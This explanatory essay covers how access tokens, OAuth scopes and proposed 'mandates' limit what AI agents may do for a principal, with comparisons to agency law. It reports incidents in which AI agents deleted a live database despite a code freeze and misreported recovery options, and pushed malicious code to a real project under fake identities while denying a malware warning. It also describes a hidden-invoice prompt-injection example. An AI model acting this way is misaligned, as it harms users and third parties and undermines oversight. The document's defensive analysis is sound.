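# Mandates and access tokens: defining what an AI agent may do on someone's behalf

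## What an access token says and what acting for someone requires

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as calling software tools, to complete a task for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents do much of their work through online services that hold a principal's records or money. The standard way for a service to decide which requests to accept is to check an access token, a credential it accepts as proof that the software presenting it may make certain requests. A mandate is a record of the authority a principal has delegated to an agent. It states the purpose, permitted actions, limits, duties, duration and who approved it. Mandates for agents are much newer than access tokens, which were in use well before AI agents existed, and have several competing designs.

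A company asks an agent to reconcile its third-quarter invoices and post adjustments of less than $500 each. Reconciling means comparing each invoice with the matching order and payment, and correcting the books where the records disagree. The finance manager gives the instruction on behalf of the company, which is the principal. The invoices and ledger are stored in an accounting service run by another firm.

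### From the manager's consent to the service's check

Before the accounting service accepts anything from the agent, it has to establish who is asking and whether that party is allowed to ask. *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI agents need authenticated delegation, distinguishes authentication, which confirms an identity, from authorization, which determines what that identity may do and access.

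The crude solution is to give the agent the manager's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists what goes wrong when people share passwords with software. The software has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets access to far more than it needs, for as long as the password lasts. To cut off one application, the owner has to change the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposes everything the password protects.

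An API key is a secret string that a service gives a customer for use in the customer's programs. With a key, the manager doesn't have to share a password, but a key used by several programs has some of the same faults as a shared password. The service can't tell the programs apart, and the company can't withdraw access from just one of them. Sharing keys is still common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. These figures are second-hand, so the decimals deserve little weight.

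OAuth 2.0, a standard from October 2012, lets software obtain limited access without either of these. Version 2.1 is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. It gathers a decade of security fixes into one document and removes features that turned out to be insecure. OAuth has four roles. In the invoice task the manager is the resource owner, who can grant access; the agent is the client, which wants it; the accounting service's data server is the resource server; and an authorization server handles consent and issues tokens. The accounting firm may well run both servers. One request then goes as follows:

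1. The agent sends the manager's browser to the authorization server, with a request that identifies the agent and lists the kinds of access it wants.
2. The authorization server logs the manager in, shows the request and asks for consent. The agent never sees the password. If the manager agrees, the server sends the browser back to the agent with a temporary code.
3. The agent proves its own identity to the authorization server and hands over the code.
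4. The authorization server checks both and returns an access token.
5. The agent sends the accounting service a request, say to post a $120 adjustment, and attaches the token.
6. The accounting service checks the token and, if it is valid, carries out the request.

The kinds of access in step 1 are called scopes. A scope is a label in the token for a kind of request that the token permits, and a token can carry several. Each authorization server defines its own scopes, such as `invoices.read` and `adjustments.write`, because OAuth doesn't define any. The server can grant fewer scopes than the client asked for, and the resource server is responsible for enforcing the ones granted.

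The authorization server evaluates its policies only when it creates a token, and after that the resource server needs only to validate the token. Hardt and colleagues present this as a simplification. It seems fine for an ordinary application, because the developer decided in advance what the application would do with the access. But an agent decides as it goes, so the manager's single consent on Monday has to cover hundreds of later requests whose content nobody, including the agent, knew at the time.

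Access tokens are short-lived to limit the damage if one leaks. For longer work, the authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the client uses to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope without asking the manager again. Anyone who obtains a bearer token can use it as the rightful client can, so the OAuth 2.1 draft recommends tokens that work only for a sender who can prove knowledge of a secret. This protects against theft but doesn't limit what the rightful client does with the token.

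### What the token carries and what it leaves out

Some tokens are random strings that the service looks up. Others hold their information in signed, readable form, and Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, sets out the common format. A token for the invoice task might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.accounting.example",
  "sub": "finance-manager-417",
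  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "aud": "https://api.accounting.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read adjustments.write",
  "iat": 1791190800,
  "exp": 1791194400,
  "jti": "b7e1c9"
}
```

The fields give the server that issued the token, the user, the client, the audience (the service that should accept the token), the scope, the times of issue and expiry, and an identifier for the token. The two long numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds since the start of 1970, and correspond to 9:00 and 10:00 UTC on Monday, 5 October 2026.

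When the token arrives, the accounting service must confirm that it is an access token and not another kind of signed object, that the issuer is the one it expects, that the audience includes the service itself, that the signature matches the issuer's published keys, and that the token has not expired. Only after these checks should the service consider the scope, together with any other information it has about the request. Bertocci leaves the details of that decision to each service.

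The token contains nothing about the third quarter or the $500. It also doesn't record why the company gave the access, what the agent must report afterwards, or what would count as the end of the job. It expires at 10:00, which has little to do with when the task ends. Reconciliation may take until Thursday, in which case the agent refreshes the token, or it may finish at 9:20, leaving the agent with forty minutes of access it doesn't need. The agent can't consult the token for guidance either, because the format forbids clients to inspect a token's contents, since the servers may change the format at any time.

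In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, a draft extension for AI agents, McGuinness (2026) considers which other parts of OAuth could hold the missing information and rejects each. The token's identifier identifies the token, not the task. A refresh token only preserves the ability to get more tokens. A consent record proves that somebody approved something, but it does not govern the work as it continues.

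The token format allows extra fields, so the company could add one for the purpose, but a field has an effect only if some software acts on it. An accounting service that doesn't recognize a "purpose" field won't refuse a request because of it. McGuinness applies this standard even to his own design, in which a token with a field that refers to the approved task doesn't qualify unless the authorization server also limits what it issues to what the approver accepted, and stops issuing when the approval ends.

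### Impersonation and delegation

If the agent logs in with the manager's own credentials, the accounting service cannot tell it from the manager. This is impersonation, and a token can produce the same effect without a password. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues write that when A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some defined context and is indistinguishable from B there. Even if those rights are narrow or last only a few minutes, this is still impersonation because the recipient cannot tell that A is the one acting.

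Under delegation the agent keeps an identity of its own, and the token names both parties. Its "sub" (subject) field holds the manager and its "act" (actor) field holds the agent:

```json
{
  "sub": "finance-manager-417",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

To get such a token, the agent sends the authorization server one token that represents the manager and another that represents itself, and the server may return a combined token. If the agent sends only the manager's token, delegation is impossible and the agent can get impersonation at most. A token can also carry a "may_act" field, which names a party eligible to become the actor.

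The "act" field explicitly records that delegation has taken place and identifies the party now acting. The ordinary token shown earlier already had the agent in its "client_id" field, but that field only identifies the software that requested the token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, adds that a client identifier is often all the identity an agent has and conveys very little about it.

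In practice, this matters most in logs. According to South, services often log an agent's call the same way as an action the user took directly. If a wrong adjustment turns up in December, the company's auditor finds the finance manager's name beside it and can't tell whether she or the agent posted it. A token with both names lets the service log both. However, McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications provide the "act" field but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token.

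Even a perfect "act" field contains only identity information. Jones and colleagues exclude details such as expiry times because these would have no meaning there. The auditor learns that the agent acted for the manager, but must look elsewhere to find out what she had asked it to do.

### Rich Authorization Requests

The $500 limit is the easiest missing piece to add. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell point out in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396) that scopes work for coarse requests, such as read access to a profile, but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their standard adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of structured objects instead of bare labels. Their main example is a bank transfer, with fields for the amount (123.50 euros) and the payee's name and account number. The authorization server shows these details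 to the user for consent, associates them with the token, and enforces them together with the bank's server.

Each object has a type, and the type determines which other fields it may contain. A few fields are common to many services, among them the actions, the locations and the kinds of data. For the invoice task the accounting service could define this:

```json
{
  "type": "ledger_adjustment",
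  "locations": ["https://api.accounting.example"],
  "actions": ["post"],
  "period": "2026-Q3",
  "amount_below": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "500.00" }
}
```

The last two fields are constraints, meaning limits that software can test. They let the service refuse a $2,300 adjustment, or an adjustment to an invoice from June.

An object permits every combination of the values it lists, so one that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" allows both actions on both. A client that should only read contacts and only write to photos therefore needs two separate objects. The authorization server must reject types and fields it does not recognise, so the company can't add a constraint that the accounting service hasn't built. No standard method exists for deciding whether one set of details is narrower than another, because the meaning of the fields depends on each service.

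Rich Authorization Requests are still scopes, though much better ones. They can describe what the agent may do in as much detail as a service will check, but they do not record what the work is for or what the agent owes the company in return for the access. McGuinness therefore builds on them, using `authorization_details` for the permitted actions and a separate object for the approved task.

### Capability, permission and authority

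People say "the agent can do it" to mean three different things. Capability means the agent has the technical means to act. Permission means a service's access controls will accept the action. Authority means the principal has entitled the agent to take it. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes authority as a legitimate right to act that starts with a person or an institution. It may come from a role, a contract or a statute, and no automated system generates its own authority.

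| Action | Capability | Permission | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a $120 adjustment to a third-quarter invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post a $2,300 adjustment to a third-quarter invoice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Post a $120 adjustment to a second-quarter invoice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete a supplier's record | Yes, it has a tool for this | No, no scope covers it | No |
| Read delivery records in the warehouse's system | Yes, it has a tool for this | No, the token is for another service | Probably yes, since reconciling may require it |

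Replacing the scopes with the detailed request above would change the second and third permissions to "no". The last row shows the opposite mismatch, where the agent may well be entitled to do something it has no token for. It also shows how much authority depends on reading the instruction sensibly.

In Bucci and Lu's account, the gap arises when somebody turns a grant into a credential. The credential may authorize a class of actions but omit the grant's conditions and purposes, so a system can comply with its credential while acting against the intent behind it. They argue that human delegates used to make up for such gaps by interpreting ambiguous instructions, asking about them or declining to act, while automated systems act as far as the rules permit. That fits older software better than agents, because a language model does interpret ambiguous instructions. South counts working out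 the scope of its own authority from free text among an agent's burdens. But the agent's reading may differ from the manager's, and no record exists against which anyone could compare the two.

A mandate is meant to be that record. For the invoice task, it would contain the purpose (third-quarter reconciliation), the constraints on period and amount, the manager's approval and an end date. It would also contain obligations. Unlike a permission, which the agent may leave unused, an obligation is something the agent must do, such as send the manager a list of every adjustment, ask her about any discrepancy of $500 or more, and stop when the books agree. Access control has trouble with obligations because a service checks the requests it receives, so it has nothing to check when the agent fails to send a report.

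An agent can also lack authority for an action that meets every constraint. Suppose a supplier's third-quarter invoice includes an instruction, in tiny white type, for any software reading it to credit the supplier with $480. This is prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads and intended to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. If the agent complies, the credit is for the right period and under the limit, and the token is valid. But the instruction came from the supplier, who is not the principal and had no authority to give.

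### Where the idea of a mandate for agents came from

In authenticated delegation, as South and colleagues describe it in a 2025 paper, a third party can confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions. Their mechanism extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the layer on top of OAuth that handles logging users in. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there, and issues it a delegation token that services can check. To book a holiday, for example, a user could paste card details into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget, but would then depend entirely on the model behaving well. South and colleagues would rather have the user authorize the agent to buy from specific booking services, which store the card securely and where explicit spending limits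 can be enforced.

The OpenID Foundation's paper followed in October 2025, with South as lead editor. It found that existing OAuth works well when an agent uses tools inside one organisation while the user is present, but may fall short when agents work unattended, cross organisational boundaries or serve several people at once. The paper called for delegation to replace impersonation and warned that people who face thousands of authorization requests will start approving them by reflex. That risk counts against any scheme that relies on asking the manager about every adjustment.

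Payments made the question urgent, because shops and banks want evidence that the customer ordered what the agent is buying. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, uses "mandate" to mean a signed record of what the customer has authorized.

Identity engineers disagree about how much new machinery agents need. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. McGuinness says it deliberately leaves open how a task becomes a set of permissions, how to capture the user's approval of it, and how later tokens stay tied to that approval. His July 2026 draft addresses these questions with an object he calls a Mission. *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction for Agents* (2026), an essay on the same proposal, traces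 the idea partly to an earlier argument that agents need something like a power of attorney instead of a credential. It also acknowledges that a similar mission concept was developed independently for AAuth, a new protocol that does not extend OAuth. *AAuth-Mission* (2026) is labelled "Exploratory Draft", and McGuinness's proposal is also a draft, not yet a standard.

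## How an agent with valid access can act without authority

When the invoice agent posts a $2,300 adjustment that it has no authority to make, nobody has stolen credentials or broken through controls, which are the threats most security work is about. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci's companion to the problem space report by Bucci and Lu, describes the threat as "the valid request made for an invalid reason".

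Bucci sorts the failures by which part of the system falls short. Authority may be badly bounded (the grant is broader than the job), badly attested (no record connects an action to the grant behind it) or badly enforced (software checks the grant when a session opens and never again). Authentication may confirm who is acting without settling whether that party should still be acting. Finally, the agent may misinterpret a perfectly valid instruction. For judging remedies, it is more useful to sort by what the principal would see go wrong:

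- The scope is wider than the task.
- The agent takes a route the principal would not have allowed.
- Text from someone else directs the agent's access.
- Harmless permissions combine into a harmful sequence.
- The purpose ends before the token does.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) uses the term "authority failure" for cases where an agent exceeds its task using access it already has. Bhushan distinguishes this from a containment failure, in which an agent breaks out of its environment, and cites OpenAI models that defeated isolation controls during research evaluations and reached other organisations' systems.

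### A scope wider than the task

According to Bucci, who gives no figures, the most common mistake people make when limiting authority is granting too broad a scope. Whoever sets up an agent doesn't know which requests the job will require. They have an incentive to allow too many, because too narrow a scope stops the work at once, while too broad a scope causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

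In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent kept changing code despite what SaaStr counts as eleven warnings in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reported.

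When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. The facts about its access are clearer. SaaStr had assumed that the app's preview and live versions used separate databases, but they shared one, and the agent could write to it.

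A narrower grant would have prevented the deletion, and Replit's fix in effect narrowed the grant. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, and for most apps the agent can view live data only through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. SaaStr also says the separation would have prevented the loss entirely.

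The freeze is harder to enforce by narrowing access. The agent needed to change code before and after it, so access that suited the project was too broad for those few days. Lemkin gave the instruction in chat, which didn't change what the agent's access permitted. SaaStr says a true code freeze was impossible to enforce in Replit's architecture at the time, and doubts that the planning-only mode Masad also promised would enforce one. A platform could build a switch that withdraws write access until the user restores it, which would be another narrower grant, but someone would still have to connect the instruction to the switch. The agent also had an obligation to report correctly on the rollback, and no access grant, however narrow or broad, would have made it do so.

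### A route the principal would not have allowed

Even when the scope fits the task, the agent chooses the method. Suppose the invoice agent finds a $120 discrepancy that it can't explain. It could search for a missing credit note or ask the manager, but it could also post a $120 adjustment to remove the difference. The token and the constraint on amount both permit the adjustment, and the books then agree, as the manager asked.

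The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described a far more serious example in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI ran a test of hacking ability 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

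Most of the 17 come from one line of activity. Mythos 5 could not find a way into the simulated target, so it searched for names associated with the target on GitHub, where many developers publish their code. It found an unrelated project and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise, according to Willison's (2026) summary of the technical report. The agent then proposed a change containing malicious code, emailed the project's maintainers under invented identities, and set up a second account to vouch for the change. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and timed the second account's supporting comment to look independent. A maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

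The agents didn't need to escape to do any of this, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often the public versions of these models would behave this way. The prompt listed which networks were in and out of scope but, as Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* points out, it did not cover how agents could use the public internet. It also did not prohibit social engineering (manipulating people into letting an attacker in). In several runs, a configuration error marked the intended entry point as out of scope, so the legitimate route looked closed. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

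Narrower access would have prevented most of it, and AISI has acted on that view. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most of the testing could resume in the autumn, after the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised how it designs tests. Access rules are hard to write, though. This agent targeted real people on GitHub, but GitHub is also a place to download tools, so a useful rule has to allow downloads while blocking new accounts and posts, rather than admit or block the whole site.

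The agent did the damage with GitHub accounts it had registered itself, not with access that AISI had issued. A token from the principal, however narrow, doesn't restrict what the agent can sign up for elsewhere. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got access another way, by reusing a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible. The token worked, although nobody had given it to the model. The model couldn't have used a token tied to its rightful sender, as the OAuth 2.1 draft recommends.

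Sometimes an agent acts through a route open to everyone, so there is no token to restrict. Bucci describes an agent and a human who together wrote a proposed internet standard on delegated authority and submitted it to the IETF through an open GitHub route without authorization from the working group concerned. The contributor was valid, and an automatic notification revealed the submission. Only a stated limit could have required the agent to ask the group first.

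### Text from someone other than the principal

The supplier's hidden instruction to credit it with $480 is a new form of an old problem. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company whose customers paid to run programs on its computers. One of these programs was a compiler, which translates the code people write into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's optional debugging output.

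The compiler also had permission to update a billing file that ordinary users could not touch. The attack takes only a few steps, which *Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture slides on the case, sets out:

1. A user runs the compiler and names the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
2. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to the billing file.
3. It may, so the check succeeds.
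4. The compiler overwrites the billing records with debugging text.

The compiler worked for both the user and Tymshare, with permissions from each, and had no way to keep the two sets of permissions separate, so Hardy called it a confused deputy. Adding rules made things worse. Every new restriction broke some legitimate program, and the condition for opening a file grew until it needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The better remedy is to make the user pass the compiler a file she has already opened instead of a file name. She then can't pass it the billing file, because she has no permission to open it.

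An agent that reads a supplier's invoice is in much the same position as the compiler, but it is easier to misdirect. The compiler took one input, a file name, at one known point, whereas an agent processes everything it reads as language. Any of that text can act as an instruction, and anyone who can send the company an invoice can supply some. Bucci calls this "confused deputy 2.0" and observes that the crafted text can redirect the agent without violating any access control. The remedy for the compiler doesn't carry over well, because the company has properly given the agent the means to post credits and the supplier only has to influence when the agent uses them.

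Similarly, one agent in the AISI runs left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Nobody at AISI had written those messages or approved them as a source of instructions.

A narrower token limits the loss here but can't prevent it. With the detailed constraints from the invoice example, the supplier gets less than $500 per request instead of any amount. But the request it wants may match, in every field, a credit the company would willingly post. The two differ in where the idea came from, and the accounting service doesn't receive that information. A stated limit such as "take instructions only from the finance manager" at least makes the violation identifiable, but it has little effect without separate defences against prompt injection.

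### Permissions that combine

The company could also issue a token that permits only adjustments below $500 on third-quarter invoices. If the agent then finds a $2,300 discrepancy, it can post five adjustments of $460. Each request passes every check, so the manager never sees the discrepancy, even though she wanted to see any of $500 or more.

The problem is worse when the permissions belong to different services. The agent needs to read invoices and email suppliers about discrepancies. If it sends one supplier a competitor's invoice as an example, it leaks confidential prices, even though the accounting service handled an ordinary read and the mail service handled an ordinary message to a known supplier. Bucci attributes the failure to the lack of any layer that evaluates several grants together when the agent acts.

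A valid authorization and a valid request can also be combined in a way nobody approved. In a deployment that Bucci describes, the system signed the authorization and the request separately, and an adversary attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The designers fixed this with a single signature over both. This works for one request, but a sequence of requests is harder because the software would need to know which later requests belong to the same sequence.

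Narrower tokens help in the first example, up to a point. The company could limit the total for each invoice, provided the accounting service keeps a running count. The leak has no comparable fix. The agent needs both permissions, so the company can't remove either. The company could restrict the agent to a fixed message template, but then the agent couldn't ask the unexpected questions that made it worth using. The manager wants to limit how two actions are combined (don't send one supplier's data to another), and that limit is much easier to state in a sentence than to express in either service's scopes.

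### A purpose that ends before the token does

Karl McGuinness, whose Mission proposal was discussed earlier, gives the standard example. A chief financial officer asks a research agent to analyse confidential figures before the company's stock market listing and prepare a board presentation. The board approves the presentation at 2:00 p.m., but at 2:05 the agent is still retrieving the figures.

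McGuinness goes through the company's controls one at a time. The token has not expired, and the access policy allows the agent to read financial data. The company issued the credential properly, for a limited window, when the agent needed it. No system has reported a risk to the agent's identity. The monitoring software detects nothing unusual because the agent is doing at 2:05 exactly what it did at 1:55. The only change is that a boardroom vote has removed the reason for the access, and the authorization server is not notified of the vote. Both McGuinness and Bucci call this ghost execution.

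The example is invented, and many agents would stop reading once they had finished the presentation. But some agents watch for changes or run on a schedule, and an agent can't stop because of a vote it hasn't been told about. In another of McGuinness's examples, a coding agent has access to a private code repository so that it can tell the team when somebody merges a particular change. The merge happens at 2:00 p.m., but the token lasts until 2:00 a.m., and the agent keeps checking the repository for those twelve hours. This may well do no harm. Leftover access matters more with unpublished financial figures, because anyone who misdirects the agent before the token expires can still reach them.

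Shortening the token's life to fifteen minutes limits the excess access to fifteen minutes only if the agent has no refresh token with which to renew the token. The company can revoke the access early, but only if someone knows that the purpose has ended and which tokens were used for it.

An agent can also lose its authority during a task. McGuinness imagines an analyst who has an agent review her team's travel expenses. Partway through, the company makes her a required approver of one of the reports. The agent is now auditing a report that its principal must approve, a conflict of interest that did not exist when she gave the instruction. The scope is no wider than before and the task isn't finished, so neither narrowing the token's scope nor shortening its lifetime would address the conflict.

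Bucci extends this to principals who fall ill or can't be reached. The draft proposes a signal called "subject agency state", which software would use to check whether the person behind a delegation can still authorize, redirect or withdraw the work. It has five levels, from normal to permanently incapacitated. At the "impaired" level, the agent would hold any new instructions and do only what the person had approved in advance for that situation. When the person no longer responds, authority would pass to someone they had designated. Bucci leaves open who would be entitled to decide that a person is impaired. Software also seems unlikely to distinguish impairment reliably from a bad week, and a wrong guess would lock people out of their own agents.

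### Why people and fixed programs could manage with the same grants

Companies have long given employees more access than their jobs require. This has led to plenty of fraud and carelessness, but offices still function, partly because people work at a limited speed and go home when they have finished. A bookkeeper who found an instruction in tiny white type on an invoice would probably call the supplier or tell her manager. A human analyst who heard that the board had approved the presentation would close the file, and she would know that she could lose her job for reading on. But as Bucci points out, only the person or institution behind an agent can be sanctioned for its misdeeds.

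Ordinary software has none of this judgment, but its developers choose its actions in advance. A payroll program may have permission to delete supplier records but never delete one, because its code contains no instruction to do so. A reviewer can read that code and list the services the program calls. The unused permission is still a risk if an attacker takes over the program.

Tymshare's compiler was also a fixed program, so a program can act without authority even when its path is known. But its engineers could at least find the single point where the user's file name went in. An agent's full path can't be inspected beforehand, because the agent works it out as it goes and may take a different one tomorrow. It is as free as an employee to choose a method, and it can make hundreds of requests before anyone looks. The company can restrict it to a preset list of services, but then it fails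 on any task that needs another service. Broad access avoids that problem but gives the agent permissions that it doesn't need and might use.

### The case for narrower and shorter-lived tokens

A sceptic can accept all of these failures and still think the right response is to narrow what tokens permit, rather than to add mandates. Both major incidents support this view, since Replit separated the databases and AISI restricted internet access without needing a record of purpose. The tools for narrowing tokens are also largely available. Bhushan cites an August 2026 analysis by NIST, the US standards agency, that emphasises short-lived credentials, each restricted to a particular service.

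The sceptic's best argument is that access controls work whether or not the agent cooperates. Lemkin stated his limit eleven times, and the agent did not keep to it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replays of the AISI test, the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. A written limit that no software enforces depends on the agent's cooperation, and if software does enforce it, the sceptic can reasonably call it an access control.

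So how far would narrower and shorter-lived tokens get?

| Failure | Narrower scope | Shorter lifetime | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope wider than the task | Prevents it, if the service can express the limit | Leaves less time for damage | Limits that arise later, such as a freeze |
| Route not allowed | Blocks the routes that somebody thought to exclude | Little effect | The choice between permitted methods, and access the agent obtains for itself |
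| Someone else's text | Limits the loss | Little effect, since one request may be enough | Whose instruction the agent is following |
| Combined permissions | Removes the unnecessary ones | Little effect if the steps come close together | Totals and sequences, especially across services |
| Purpose ended | No effect, since the scope was right for the task | Reduces the excess, if nothing renews the token | Finding out that the purpose has ended |

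The sceptic is right about almost all of the first row and a good part of the second, which are also the rows with the best-documented incidents. For the other three, the argument for mandates relies more on reasoning and invented examples, although the confused deputy comes from real events. A company with overly broad tokens should therefore narrow them before it considers mandates.

The tokens in the table could be made narrower. The server could check each request and, if it is proper, issue a fresh token valid for a few seconds. This would deal with much of the last column, since the server could refuse the fifth $460 adjustment or stop issuing tokens at 2:00 p.m. But if it asked the manager about every request, she would soon start approving everything, or grant broad access to stop the questions, which Bucci treats as a failure of its own. The server therefore has to decide most requests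 by itself, and for that it needs information about the task, what the agent has already done, which conditions the manager set, and whether she still wants the work done. None of this is in the scope, so the server has to get it from another source.

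## How the law separates the power to act from the duties of the agent

A sales representative's signature can bind her employer, and the customer who relies on it usually hasn't seen her instructions. The law therefore separates the question of whether her act binds the employer towards the customer from the question of whether her agreement with the employer allowed it. Lawyers also call such a representative an agent, but unlike an AI agent, a legal agent is always a person or an organisation, and many of the rules depend on that.

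### Vollmacht and Auftrag

German law has separate terms for the power and the duties. A Vollmacht is a power to act in someone's name with direct legal effect for that person (sections 164 onwards of the Civil Code). An Auftrag, usually translated as "mandate", is an agreement to handle a matter for someone (sections 662 onwards). Strictly speaking, an Auftrag is unpaid, but the Code applies most of the same rules to paid work.

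Legal historians credit the separation to the jurist Paul Laband. In an 1866 article on the German commercial code, he argued that lawyers had confused the Auftrag, an agent's duty to carry out a task, with the Vollmacht, the power to bind the principal, because the two often occur together. A clerk whose boss asks her to prepare an order that only he may sign has an Auftrag but no Vollmacht. An agent's power can also exceed her instructions. Under German law, a firm can grant a Prokura, a broad commercial power of representation, but cannot limit its scope towards outsiders. If the firm tells the holder to sign nothing above €500 and she signs a contract for €700, the contract still binds the firm, which can then claim its loss from her.

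With an ordinary Vollmacht, the principal can choose where to put the limit. If he puts a €500 limit in the Vollmacht, a €700 contract doesn't bind him unless he approves it afterwards. If the limit is only in the Auftrag, the contract binds him and he has a complaint against his representative. The company with the invoice agent has a similar choice. It can put the $500 limit in the token's authorization details, where the accounting service will enforce it, or only in the instruction, which the service doesn't receive.

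The two sides are still linked, because under German law a Vollmacht ends by default when the relationship behind it ends. But if the principal told an outsider about the power directly, or gave the representative a signed document to show, the outsider can rely on the power until the principal gives notice or gets the document back. This protection doesn't apply if the outsider knows or ought to know that the power has ended (sections 170 to 173). An access token works much like such a document. In the board presentation example, the service that holds the figures has no reason to refuse the token after the vote.

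The Auftrag also imposes duties that a token does not. Under section 665, a representative may depart from her instructions when she can assume that the principal would agree if he knew the facts, but she must first tell him and wait for his decision, unless delay would be dangerous. Section 666 requires her to keep him informed and to account for what she did.

### A $700 adjustment under the common-law rules

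US law makes a similar distinction but has no such pair of words for it. The usual reference is the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) from the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement summarises the law that courts have developed, and courts often follow it even though it isn't legislation.

Suppose a human bookkeeper does the invoice task, with the same instruction to post only adjustments below $500. She concludes that the company has underpaid a supplier and posts an adjustment that adds $700 to what the company owes. The accounting service sends the supplier a new statement.

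The bookkeeper has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the company has communicated to her that it wants her to do so. She has none under the plain words of the instruction, but if the manager had seen three earlier adjustments of about $700 and let them pass, she might reasonably think that the limit no longer applied. Because the test applies at the time of the act, it also covers cases where the purpose of the authority has ended. An analyst can't reasonably believe that the company still wants her to read the figures once she has heard about the board's vote, though perhaps she can if nobody has told her.

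Instructions are often vaguer than "below $500". An article on the legal site Mondaq describes an office that tells an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. It is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase is within the configured spending limit and substitution rule. The limit and the rule help show what the office authorized, but they aren't conclusive, because authority also depends on what the instruction reasonably conveyed and how much discretion it left.

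Apparent authority requires the supplier to reasonably believe that the bookkeeper may act for the company. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that this belief must be traceable to something the company said or did. If the company told its suppliers that she settles invoice discrepancies and didn't mention a limit, the $700 adjustment probably binds the company. It wouldn't if the supplier knew of the limit or relied only on the bookkeeper's own assurances.

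This rule also handles the hidden instruction for a $480 credit sensibly, because a supplier that planted the instruction can't reasonably believe that the company wanted the credit.

A textbook passage in Alexi's *Contract Formation the Principal and the Third Party* justifies making the company pay for an act it had forbidden, harsh as that may seem. It notes that one of two innocent parties must bear the loss, and that the principal is perhaps better placed to find out whether the representative is trustworthy. It describes the representative as having the power to bind the principal but no right to do so, so the principal can sue her.

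If the bookkeeper had neither kind of authority, the company can still ratify the adjustment afterwards. DeMott, the scholar responsible for drafting the Restatement, describes ratification in *Ratification* as the principal's one-sided assent to be bound by an unauthorized act, with the same effect as if the authority had existed from the start. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, the principal must consciously decide to approve, with full knowledge of the relevant events. A manager who reads the $700 entry and keeps it has probably ratified it, but one who clicks "approve all" on a list of 300 adjustments probably hasn't, at least by that standard.

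None of these rules determines what the bookkeeper owes the company. The Restatement covers that separately, and the same $700 entry can breach some of her duties without breaching others:

- **Obedience:** She must stay within her actual authority and follow lawful instructions. Without an excuse such as the manager's earlier tolerance, she has breached this duty even if the supplier really was owed $700.
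- **Care:** She must work as carefully as bookkeepers normally do. If she checked the order and the delivery record, she has met this duty. She could breach it with a careless $40 adjustment.
- **Loyalty:** She must act for the company's benefit in the matter. If the supplier is paying her for favours, she has breached this duty whatever the amount.
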